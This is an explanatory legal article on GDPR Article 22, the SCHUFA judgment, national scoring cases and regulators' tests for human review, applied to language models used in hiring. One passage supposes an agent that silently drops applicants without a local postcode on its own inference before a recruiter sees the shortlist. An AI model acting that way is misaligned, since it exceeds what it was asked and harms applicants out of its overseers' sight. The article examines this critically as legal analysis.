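# Data protection rights on automated decisions and the outputs of general-purpose language models

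## The rights, the laws and the ways a language model affects people

In data protection law, a right against automated decisions protects people from having a machine alone decide something important about them, such as whether they get a loan, a benefit or a job. It usually comes with rights to have a person look at the case, to contest the result and to learn how the machine reached it. The best-known version is Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which governs how organisations handle information about people across the EU. Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act and section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act are similar, and *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) reprints similar provisions from Morocco, Senegal and Uruguay.

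The legislators who wrote these rules had credit checks, tax controls and personality profiles in mind. They did not foresee a program that reads and writes ordinary prose and can comment on a job application, then on a medical letter. Whether the rights still work for such a program depends a good deal on how their present wording came about.

### From SAFARI to Article 22

The rule began in France, where *Le Monde* published a story in March 1974 about SAFARI, a government project to use one identification number across all public files. Vitalis, in *Informatique et liberté*, recalls that the headline played on the acronym, describing the project as a hunt for the French. The prime minister banned new links between files without his approval, and the government set up a commission to propose safeguards.

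The Commission informatique et libertés (1975) found few actual abuses but was concerned about the future, including the computer models that planners had begun to use for city transport and river basins. It wrote that the official in charge can rarely analyze such a model and has only common sense with which to question something that looks scientific, so power shifts to the specialists who built it. The first remedy it proposed was to treat the model as one tool among several and never to rely on its conclusions alone. Those models did not judge individuals, but the commission also considered personnel decisions. Before a company used computers to select staff for training or to prepare dismissals, it wanted works councils to know how much the computer would decide and how much people would assess case by case.

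The government's bill of August 1976 covered only courts and public administration, but Parliament extended it to private decisions. Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), prohibited any administrative or private decision that involved a judgement of human conduct from having an automated profile as its sole basis. The rule for court decisions omits the word "sole", so a judge could not base a decision on such a profile even in part. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results invoked against them. The law dates from 6 January 1978 and came fully into force on 1 January 1980, according to the *1er rapport annuel 1978 1980* (1980) of CNIL, the French supervisory authority (the public body that enforces data protection law).

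Djeffal searched the parliamentary papers for the legislators' reasons. The legislators had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that decisions would lose their humane character, though they conceded that human judges err too. They also feared that officials would use the computer to escape responsibility. They were anticipating these problems, since hardly any such systems existed in France.

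Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, counts fewer than a handful of countries with a rule comparable to the French one before the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, whose Article 15 obliged every member state to adopt one. The European Commission's first draft of the article, from 1990, was close to a translation of the French text. Over the next two years, the Commission gave two reasons for the rule. The first was that a person loses any influence over a decision that an institution bases solely on their "data shadow". The second was that a machine's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

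That worry about over-trust concerns people who decide with a machine's help, but the negotiated text covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which excludes most decisions of that kind. The European Parliament tried to close this gap when the EU replaced the Directive with the GDPR. Its 2014 draft would have barred profiling with significant effects if it rested "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and would have required a human assessment with an explanation. The final compromise dropped "predominantly". Anyone who argues that Article 22 should cover a model that only advises must account for that choice, although the meaning of "solely" remains open to argument.

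### The people and the roles

The GDPR protects the data subject, the identifiable person whom personal data are about. Personal data are any information relating to that person. *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025), a chapter on how the regulation applies to AI systems, notes that this includes opinions and assessments as well as facts. A recruiter's note that an applicant "seems unreliable" is therefore personal data about the applicant. The training text *Data Protection and Large Language Models* points out that the same sentence can also be personal data when a language model generates it, even if it is false.

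Most duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. *AI Meets the GDPR* gives the example of a company that keeps a backup of its customer records with a cloud provider. The company remains the controller even though the provider picks the hardware and the security settings, because the company decides which data to keep, for how long and who may see them. Who counts as the controller depends on who in fact decides, whatever label the contract uses.

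Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as work performance, health, reliability or economic situation. Ranking applicants by how well they would do the job is profiling. Article 22 applies to the decision that may follow from profiling, and does not forbid profiling itself.

### What Article 22 provides

Paragraph 1 gives the data subject a right against any decision based "solely on automated processing, including profiling", if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right applies only if there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and its effects are serious enough. The preamble's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention".

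A decision is usually understood to be solely automated if it is made without meaningful human involvement, meaning review by someone who has the authority, competence and information to change the outcome and actually uses them. "Solely" cannot mean that no human ever touched the system, since people write and configure every program. Bygrave pointed out, about the Directive, that the right would then never apply to anything.

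Commentators disagree about whether paragraph 1 is a right that a person must invoke or a prohibition that binds controllers from the start. Its wording and its place in the chapter on data subjects' rights favour reading it as a right. Thomas Helbing, a lawyer, argues in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* that it is a prohibition, because a right that people must invoke does not protect those who have not heard of it. Djeffal notes that if enforcement depends on individual complaints, a controller may break the rule and gamble that few people will complain.

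Paragraph 2 lists three exceptions. An organisation may take a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. The consent exception is newer than the Directive, whose Article 15 did not include it. The Commission ruled it out while the Directive was under negotiation.

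Paragraph 3 requires safeguards for decisions made under the contract and consent exceptions. The controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. The preamble also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but paragraph 3 does not. Lawyers have argued over this omission since.

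Paragraph 4 restricts the use of sensitive data. These are data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Even when one of the three exceptions applies, the decision may not rest on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Safeguards are required in either case. This constrains hiring because an ordinary CV may mention a union post, a church youth group or a year off for illness, and a program that processes the whole CV also processes those details.

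### How a language model differs from a credit score

A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text until it can continue any text plausibly. It writes its answer one small piece at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over the possible next pieces. Further training makes it follow instructions. These models are general-purpose, meaning they can do many tasks and are not built for one kind of decision. The provider is the company that develops such a model and offers it to others, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it in its own work.

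A classic credit score works quite differently from a language model. In a simple invented example, everyone starts at 300 points, gains 20 for each year with the same employer and loses 60 for each missed payment. The formula uses a fixed list of inputs to produce one number for one purpose. The same details always give the same score, and a clerk could work out by hand which missed payment led to a refusal. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

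A language model can take a whole application letter as input, including anything the applicant happened to mention, and can produce a mark out of ten, a paragraph of praise, a draft email or a question. The user's instruction sets the purpose, so an office that bought a model to translate letters can start using it to rank job candidates within hours, without new software and perhaps without the data protection officer knowing. Because the model draws its words from a probability distribution, the same application may get a seven on one run and a six on the next. A deployer can reduce this randomness, but a small change in the wording of the instruction or a new version of the model may still change the result.

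None of this takes language models outside Article 22. The GDPR's preamble states that protection should be technologically neutral, and paragraph 1 has no condition about the kind of program. But several of the rights assume something like the scorecard. Bygrave inferred from the Directive that decision-makers must be able to understand and document the logic of the automated steps, at least by setting out which categories of data they apply and what role each plays. This takes a few lines for the scorecard, but a language model has no list of factors to copy out, so a deployer that wants one has to make the model work through a fixed set of questions or test how its answers change.

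### One employer, 400 applications

An employer that advertises a job and receives 400 applications could use a general-purpose model in any of the first three ways below. The fourth does not involve the employer.

- (A) The model reads each application, rejects applicants and sends them the emails. Nobody at the employer looks at an application before its rejection goes out.
- (B) The model gives each application a score. A recruiter sees the scores and decides whom to invite.
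- (C) A recruiter asks the model to summarise the applications, reads the summaries and decides.
- (D) An applicant pastes the advertisement and a CV into a chatbot and asks whether it is worth applying.

The same model could be used in all four cases, which differ in who acts on its output. In A, no person stands between the output and the applicant. B and C are advisory uses, in which the output goes to a person who makes the decision. They differ in what the recruiter sees. A score is openly an evaluation, so the recruiter can at least ask whether it is fair. A summary looks neutral, but if it leaves out the one certificate the job requires, the applicant may be rejected just as surely, with no score for anyone to question.

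In A, B and C the employer is the controller because it decides why and how to process the applications. The roles in D are less obvious, since the applicant supplies the data and asks for the verdict. D can still cause harm, because someone the chatbot discourages may never apply, and the employer will not know about them.

### One output or the model's behaviour

An applicant in case A might suspect that she lost out because of a three-year gap in her CV. She may want the employer to look at her application again, or she may want the model to stop marking people down for such gaps. Whether a person can challenge one output about them is a separate legal question from whether such challenges can change how the model behaves in general.

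Article 22 concerns individual decisions, so it suits the request for a fresh look much better, but the right it gives is limited. Bygrave wrote that under the Directive, a successful objection obliged the controller to review the criteria behind the decision critically, but not to change them. Thomas Helbing similarly reads the GDPR as requiring that a human reviewer reconsider the case on its merits, while allowing the reviewer to confirm the result.

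Neither was writing about a hiring model, and a language model adds a further obstacle, because the employer may have little power over the model's behaviour. According to *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, providers have the expertise to modify a model but often do not know how a particular customer uses it, while deployers know the use but typically cannot alter the model. The employer can rewrite its instruction to the model, switch to another model or go back to reading applications itself. It may well do one of these if a hundred rejected applicants win their challenges, but every other company that uses the same model will still get the old behaviour.

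Djeffal reads Article 22 more ambitiously, as a duty about design. He argues that an organisation that automates decisions must build people's rights and interests into the system from the beginning, and that these can include the interests of groups. A tendency to penalise CV gaps would then be a defect that the employer should have looked for before the first email went out, whether or not anyone complained. He concedes that this side of the article has so far gone largely unrecognised. The duty is also limited by the text, because paragraph 3 requires only the controller, which in case A is the employer, to implement safeguards. The GDPR's preamble says only that companies that make the products controllers use "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account.

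## When a model's output counts as a decision

Article 22 applies only to decisions, a term the GDPR does not define. When a model only advises, as in cases B and C, the employer can answer any complaint by arguing that the model just produced text and the recruiter decided. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected a similar argument in a dispute about a German credit score.

### The SCHUFA judgment

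SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and shops how creditworthy people are. It assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and uses that group's payment history to calculate how likely the person is to pay.

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused the claimant, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, 85.96% according to Nathan Genicot in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked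 the CJEU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU examined the three conditions of Article 22(1) in turn and confirmed that all of them must be met: there must be a decision, it must be solely automated, and it must have serious effects.

The judges interpreted "decision" using the article's wording and the preamble. The article covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts with legal effects, and the preamble adds that a decision "may include a measure". The judges concluded that the concept is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, in this case the probability that someone will pay.

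The judges dealt with the condition about automated processing in one paragraph, without examining what happened at the bank. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring is profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question already described it as automated. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, points out that a bank employee made the final decision, and that companies had until then assumed Article 22 did not apply when a human took the last step.

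On the effects, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". They held that establishing a score is itself a decision when the score plays such a "determining role". SCHUFA's calculation therefore counts as a decision because of how the lender acts on it, although SCHUFA has no say in what the lender does.

The CJEU reasoned that treating SCHUFA's score as mere preparation for the bank's decision would leave a gap in legal protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score's logic to OQ, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might have to explain its refusal but could not, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score. The court also saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

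The judgment also settled that Article 22(1) binds controllers even if nobody invokes it. The CJEU called it a "prohibition in principle", which is how Thomas Helbing argues it should be read. SCHUFA's scoring is therefore unlawful where lenders rely on it to this degree, unless one of the exceptions applies.

The CJEU left that last point to the Wiesbaden court. The only possible basis for an exception was the section on scoring in the German data protection act. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about that section because it regulates the use of a score and not its creation. No ruling seems to have appeared since the case returned to that court.

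### How national courts have applied "draws strongly"

The CJEU did not have to say how strongly a decision-maker must rely on a score, because the Wiesbaden court's question already assumed that the reliance was strong enough. The wording also differs between languages. German was the language of the case, and the German text uses *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively" than to "strongly". National courts have had to work out the test for themselves, and they have not agreed.

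Austria's public employment service planned to require its advisers to use a tool called AMAS from January 2021. AMAS used ten kinds of data, including age group, gender, health impairments and care duties, to calculate how likely a jobseeker was to be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. It sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects. Advisers were to discuss the result with the jobseeker and make the final decision. The data protection authority banned the tool in August 2020, but a federal administrative court lifted the ban, partly because the advisers made the final decision.

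Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), annulled the lower court's ruling. It held that the advisers' final say did not settle whether the score counted as a decision, since the lender in SCHUFA had the final say too. Guidelines and training might show that advisers would not rely exclusively on the score, but the score could still be decisive in which group a jobseeker ended up in. The lower court had to establish which other factors the advisers considered and how much weight they gave to each.

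Applying SCHUFA within a single organisation takes it well beyond its facts. The CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection for a person caught between two companies, and that gap does not arise when one organisation runs the tool and takes the decision. A critic can add that the legislators dropped "predominantly" from the draft of Article 22, and that treating a decisive score inside one organisation as enough more or less restores the word. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof answered that a separation between the calculation and the decision it shapes, which may be only formal, should not take the calculation outside the prohibition. That is a reasonable reading of the CJEU's concern about circumvention, but the CJEU has not confirmed it.

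When the case came back, the federal administrative court again found no automated decision, on 1 September 2025. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the court relied on the advisers' real authority to override the assessment. The advisers could also draw on additional information, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). AMAS had never been used nationwide, so nobody could count how often advisers departed from it in ordinary practice. The employment service gained little from winning, because it had already had to delete the data and the project has been scrapped, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*.

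German courts have mostly dealt with people who sued a credit agency to stop it from scoring them at all. The courts disagree mainly about how to prove that a score strongly influenced a company's decision. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court LG Bayreuth assumed that it did if the company pays for the agency's service, unless someone shows otherwise, presumably because companies do not pay for scores they ignore.

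The higher regional court in Munich puts the burden of proof on the claimant. It gives its fullest reasoning in *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche wegen automatisierter Bonitätsscoreermittlung durch Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2025), a September order announcing that it intended to dismiss an appeal. The judges asked whether the person deciding still has a choice, or whether anything besides the score can influence the outcome. They doubted that the Wiesbaden finding holds for most loans, since German law obliges lenders to look at income, assets and collateral as well. The claimant had missed payments in the past, and the agency reported those along with the score. A bank might well have refused him for the missed payments alone. He pointed to three refusals but did not prove the reasons for them, although he could have offered a lender's clerk as a witness.

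The Munich judges also suggested how credit agencies could keep their scores from counting as automated decisions. An agency could contractually require lenders not to rely exclusively on a bad score and to give real weight to other factors. Such a clause might change how lenders behave, but it is poor evidence that they actually consider those factors.

In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) also required a specific decision. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and a bad score could lead it to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The lower court never established whether the company had refused him this way, but thought the possibility was enough to oblige the credit agency to explain its logic. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof disagreed and annulled the ruling.

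Under both lines of case law, people get the special information about automated decisions only after showing that a score decided their case, but they often need that information to show it. Bayreuth's presumption would solve this problem, but it would also apply to some lenders who make their own decisions.

*Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) notes a new request for a preliminary ruling on Article 22 and automated scoring in credit checks, so the CJEU may rule further. Its *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment of February 2025 concerned the explanation owed to the person affected and set no threshold for reliance.

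### The argument for language models

No court or supervisory authority appears to have applied the SCHUFA test to a language model. The case for doing so is an argument by analogy, and it runs like this:

1. When a model scores an identifiable person or recommends something about them, it processes personal data automatically and evaluates that person.
2. The concept of a decision covers an evaluation on which somebody else acts, whatever form the evaluation takes.
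3. The person who takes the last step draws strongly on the model's output.
4. That last step affects the data subject significantly.
5. So producing the output is itself a solely automated decision, and Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies.

The premise about significance holds easily enough for a refused job, since the preamble uses automated recruiting as an example. The analogy could fail on the premises about form and reliance.

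A model can write "solid experience, probably impatient with routine work, do not invite" about an applicant. This evaluates the applicant's expected performance, so it fits the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers "any form" of automated processing. The preamble does require "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" for profiling, and the CJEU repeated this requirement in SCHUFA, perhaps with only statistical forecasts in mind. But the requirement tells controllers how to profile people properly, so a chatbot's failure to meet it is hardly a reason to exempt the chatbot.

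The better objection is that a number can trigger a refusal without anyone reading it, whereas somebody has to read a paragraph. A bank can automatically refuse everyone who scores below 90%, while a recruiter who reads three sentences about an applicant at least has the opportunity to disagree with them. The difference is real, but it mostly affects how much the recruiter relies on the output, and it disappears if a second program scans the text for "do not invite" and sends the rejections.

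Article 22 refers to a decision's basis and effects, not to the purpose of the software, so it should matter little that a general-purpose model was not built to make decisions. SCHUFA produces scores to sell to lenders, whereas a general-purpose model has no such fixed purpose, but a recruiter who asks one for a ranking supplies the purpose.

It is harder to say whether an output counts as a decision when nobody asked the model for an evaluation. Suppose an office has a model translate an applicant's letter from Portuguese, and the applicant may lose the job because the translation turns "I led the project" into "I helped with the project". The GDPR's preamble describes the decision as one "evaluating personal aspects", and a translation does not evaluate anyone. Article 22 itself is a little wider, since it covers automated processing "including profiling", which implies that other processing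 can count too. A court could rule either way, but an ordinary mistranslation looks more like inaccurate data than a decision.

### Proving that someone relied on it

The premise about reliance is the weakest in practice. If a model marks 300 of the 400 applications "do not invite" and the recruiter rejects 297 of those, the 99% agreement looks like the "almost all cases" of SCHUFA. But the recruiter may have read every application and rejected those 297 because the applicants lacked a licence that the job requires.

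The employer could test this by giving 60 of the marked applications, with the marks removed, to a second recruiter of similar experience. If she rejects 57 of them, the marks probably changed few outcomes. If she rejects only 30, the marks influenced many of the rejections. (These numbers are invented.) Even if she rejects 57, the first recruiter may never have opened the files, in which case the model decided the cases, even though it was right about most people. A court would therefore want evidence of both how the first recruiter worked, such as the employer's records of which files that recruiter opened, and whether the outcomes would have differed without the marks.

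A job applicant has none of this evidence. The Munich court expected its claimant to know which lender had refused him and to call the clerk. A rejected applicant knows who rejected her, but usually not that a model was involved. Bayreuth's presumption would help her only partly. If the employer pays for software that screens applicants, it is fair to presume that the software's results matter. But a subscription to a general chatbot that staff also use for emails and spreadsheets is very weak evidence of how the employer picks people.

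Genicot points out a related problem that, under SCHUFA, the same score is a decision if one bank treats it as the only criterion but not if another treats it as one factor among several. Controllers have to tell people about automated decisions when they collect the data, or soon after obtaining it from elsewhere, and at that point the credit agency cannot know how buyers will use the score. He suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives consumers access to their scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever the later use.

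That remedy does not transfer well to language models. Every SCHUFA score evaluates somebody, but a general-purpose model writes about people for many purposes. If every sentence it wrote about a person were a decision, summarising the minutes of a meeting would fall under Article 22. It seems more workable to ask what the deployer set the model up to do. An employer that instructs a model to rate applicants knows in advance that it is evaluating people for a selection, so it can tell them, even if the recruiter later departs from some ratings. This test would not satisfy the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which requires a specific decision before it grants access to the logic. But its ruling concerned a request for information after the fact, and a duty to warn people beforehand can hardly depend on what happens later.

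### Cases A to D

Case A does not need SCHUFA at all. The decision is the rejection that the model sends, and the preamble's recruiting example covers it.

In case B the answer depends on what the recruiter does with the scores. If she invites the twenty highest-scoring applicants and never opens the other 380 applications, the score plays a determining role for those 380, and the case is closely analogous to SCHUFA. It is closer to AMAS, though, because one employer runs the whole process, so the analogy needs the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's extension. If she reads everything and uses the scores only to choose the order of reading, there is probably no automated decision. Most real cases will lie in between, with a recruiter who reads the top hundred carefully and skims the rest. The Munich test would tend to favour the employer there, because other factors can influence the recruiter. The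 Verwaltungsgerichtshof's test is less favourable to the employer, because it depends on how much those other factors count.

If the recruiter in case C reads only the summaries, she relies entirely on the model for what she knows about an applicant. But unlike the output in case B, a summary contains no verdict, so there is no evaluation to call a decision. The applicant's best argument is that choosing which facts to keep is already an evaluation of what matters about her. No court seems to have accepted that argument, and SCHUFA does not require it.

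Case D most likely falls outside Article 22. The Munich judges considered scores that the agency sends only to the person concerned, and held that such scores cannot guide a lender who never sees them. The applicant who asks a chatbot whether to apply is in a similar position, because she acts on the answer and the employer never sees it. The judges added that if a person passes such a score to a lender herself, her consent brings the case under an exception. That seems hasty, because handing over a document is not obviously explicit consent to a decision based on it alone.

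### False statements, missing facts and chains of small steps

A landlord asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant by name, and it falsely answers that he has a fraud conviction. If the landlord refuses him for that reason, the answer played the determining role, and the broad concept of a decision might cover it. But SCHUFA rested on a settled practice among banks, and this case involves a single landlord who may never ask a chatbot again. The tenant would also have to find out about the answer. If nobody acts on it, the recent rulings weigh clearly against calling it a decision. The Munich court treated a score that nobody receives as a purely internal matter, both in its September order and earlier in *Kein Anspruch auf Erstellung eines automatisierten Scorewertes* (OLG München, 2025). The tenant's better route is to complain about inaccurate data.

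Suppose a benefits office has a model condense a forty-page medical file to one page, and the page omits the one letter that supports the claim. The caseworker refuses the benefit but would have granted it had she seen the letter, so the omission in effect decided the case. This is worse than an incomplete score like the one AMAS produced. AMAS ignored motivation, debts and housing, among other things, but the adviser met the jobseeker in person and could ask about them. A caseworker who reads only the summary has no reason to suspect that a letter is missing. The claimant could argue from SCHUFA that the summary was more than a preparatory act, because it determined the outcome before any person got involved. The office would reply that the model evaluated nothing and that the caseworker applied the law to the facts she had. If the claimant can show that caseworkers routinely decide from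 the summary alone, her argument seems the better one, but it goes beyond anything the CJEU has decided.

Agents make the decision harder to find. An agent is a language model that works through a task step by step on its own, using other programs such as a mailbox or a calendar. Suppose the employer tells an agent to find five good candidates and propose interview times. The agent starts by collecting the attachments, converting them to text and removing duplicates. At step seven of twenty, it drops every application without a local postcode because it has inferred that the job requires early shifts. At the last step, it shows the recruiter five names, and she reviews all five carefully and approves them.

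*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021), published two years before SCHUFA, examines decisions with several stages, some manual and some automated, and identifies five complications for Article 22. A process may have adequate human input overall but still be fully automated for some people. It may be unclear which stage is the decision. Courts must choose whether potential effects count as significant or only those that actually occur. An early automated stage can rule out an outcome before a person gets involved. Attention to the final stage can distract from the earlier ones. Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could derive clear and consistent rules from Article 22 for many realistic cases.

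The agent produces almost all of these at once. A recruiter made a decision about the five candidates on the list but not about the applicant without a local postcode, though the employer can truthfully say that a recruiter reviewed the result. It seems better to ask, for each person, which step removed them and whether anyone with a say in the outcome looked at their case before or after it. On that approach, step seven was a solely automated decision about everyone it dropped, however carefully the recruiter reviewed the five finalists. A court that examined each step separately would see step seven as a trivial filter, and one that examined only the last step would find that a person decided, so both would miss what happened to the applicant.

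SCHUFA supports this approach to the extent that the CJEU refused to treat an early step as mere preparation when that step largely determines the result. The case is less helpful on proof, because SCHUFA's score was a number on file under a person's name, whereas the agent's postcode rule may exist only as a line in a log, if the employer keeps logs. Without a log, the applicant cannot identify the step that excluded her, and the employer may not be able to either.

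## Human involvement: when advice leaves the decision outside the rule

Suppose a model outputs "do not invite" for the same job applicant in two cases. In case A the rejection is sent automatically, so the employer needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22 and has to provide safeguards. In case B a recruiter sees the output and clicks "reject". If her role counts as meaningful human involvement, Article 22 and its safeguards do not apply, as the Dutch supervisory authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, confirms in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

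Read literally, "solely" would let almost any human contribution take a decision outside the rule. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, note that several commentators thought a company could avoid the rule by adding a person with some discretion at the end. This would take little time, since a recruiter who spends two seconds on each click can confirm 300 rejections in ten minutes.

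### What regulators ask of the reviewer

Under joint guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in February 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding nominal human involvement. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the authorities' cooperation body, endorsed the guidelines that May. The Spanish authority, the AEPD, restates the test in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying automatically generated profiles, with no actual influence on the result, does not take the decision out of Article 22.

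The UK's version of the GDPR contains a similar test. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK supervisory authority, explains the phrase in its March 2026 draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The consultation on the draft closed in May, and in November ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The draft's criteria for the reviewer elaborate on the 2018 test, and some are much harder to meet than others when the advice comes from a language model.

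Reviewers may have formal authority to overrule an algorithm and still not use it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the consultation version of guidance by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes Polish employment offices where staff rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes. A handbook had told them that the system recorded every change they made. The document also gives the example of a recruiter who doubts, after an interview, that a candidate can lead, then sees that an algorithm has rated the candidate's leadership a 9 based on the cover letter. She finds her impression harder to defend than the score. A language model would probably make this worse, since it can also write a fluent justification for the 9.

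Competence is the difficult criterion. The ICO wants reviewers to have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests checking whether reviewers know which inputs matter most, how the output changes when an input changes and how often the algorithm is wrong. It thinks organisations can generally arrange good human review of algorithms that follow fixed rules, but that this is harder with machine learning. No recruiter can explain the inner logic of a general-purpose model. If competence required that, no review of a language model's advice could be meaningful, and every advisory use with serious effects would fall under Article 22.

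On a less drastic reading, the recruiter must know how such models typically go wrong and be able to check the verdict against the application. She is better placed to do this than a bank clerk with a credit score, because if the model writes "no forklift licence", she can check the CV.

That works only if she has the CV. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of an algorithm that flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, when a supervisor would quickly notice that the worker had a dentist appointment. If a reviewer cannot consider anything beyond the algorithm's data, the decision may still be "solely automated". The recruiter can open the application in case B, but in case C she sees only the summary, even though she has full authority.

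The Dutch document raises little concern about arrangements that look like case C. It contrasts an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker", which leaves the teacher only a verdict to check, with one that supplies data from which the teacher draws a conclusion. A summary resembles the second arrangement, except that the model has chosen the data and may have misstated them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Its guidance, *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), describes a hypothetical institution whose staff check every AI-generated summary against what the candidate supplied. A recruiter in case C who skips this step still weighs the candidates herself, so her decision does not seem to be "solely" automated. But she has not considered all the relevant data, and an applicant could fairly argue that the guidelines require her to.

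The ICO requires human involvement to come before the employer applies the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. An appeal after the rejection email therefore does not take case A out of the rule. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no minimum time for a review because the time needed depends on the context, but it considers a review less meaningful the less time the reviewer has. It cites research on social media moderators, who typically get a few seconds per post.

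### Every applicant, not every process

The ICO says that occasional spot checks are insufficient, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. In *Meaningful human involvement*, it examined recruitment tools that scored candidates on things like written applications and skills tests. Hiring managers saw the scores on a dashboard and picked people for the next stage. Most of the employers the ICO dealt with described their tools as decision support, but it found that in practice the employers were using them to make solely automated decisions. It frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the lower-scoring candidates' scores or answers.

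In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The rule does not apply when a recruiter goes through all the scores and answers, also has the CVs, and then decides on each candidate.

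So the same recruiter can make both human and automated decisions. If she reads only the twenty best-scoring of the 400 applications in case B, then on the ICO's approach Article 22's UK successor covers the other 380 but not those twenty. The employer can either have someone properly consider all 400, or accept that it is making automated decisions and provide the safeguards. The ICO does not describe these tools as language models, and its findings are not a ruling against a particular employer, but its reasoning does not depend on how the tool produces the score.

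The draft guidance makes one exception for simple filters. If a person sets a rule in advance and the system only applies it, the ICO treats the outcome as that person's decision. Its example is a shop that decides which payment cards to accept. An employer that tells an agent to reject everyone without a driving licence could rely on this exception. The employer whose agent inferred that applicants need a local postcode could not, because nobody there had set that rule.

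### Uber and Ola

Courts have examined claims of human review in disputes between drivers and the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. None of these cases involved a language model. The drivers wanted information, but the companies had to explain the logic of a decision only if it was solely automated and serious enough. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Ola to explain a system of penalties and deductions. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), no Dutch court had previously recognised a right to such an explanation.

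On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three rulings, two on Uber and one on Ola. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber & Ola found to violate drivers' rights* lists decisions that met the test, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating "fraud probability scores" and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud.

Human review was the main issue in the deactivation case, brought by four drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* recounts that Uber accused them of fraud and closed their accounts without any personal contact, which cost them a good deal of income. Uber argued that a human had been involved, but the court found the reviews "only a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The court held that Uber had wrongly refused the requests of three of the drivers.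 For the fourth, the evidence did not sufficiently show this, as BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports. Eurofound also records a €584,000 penalty against Uber in October 2023, when a court found that it had failed to comply.

The ruling matters for advisory use because it went against Uber even though people were involved between the fraud signal and the closing of the account. If an employer defends case B by pointing to its recruiter, a court will probably ask what she contributed to the decision.

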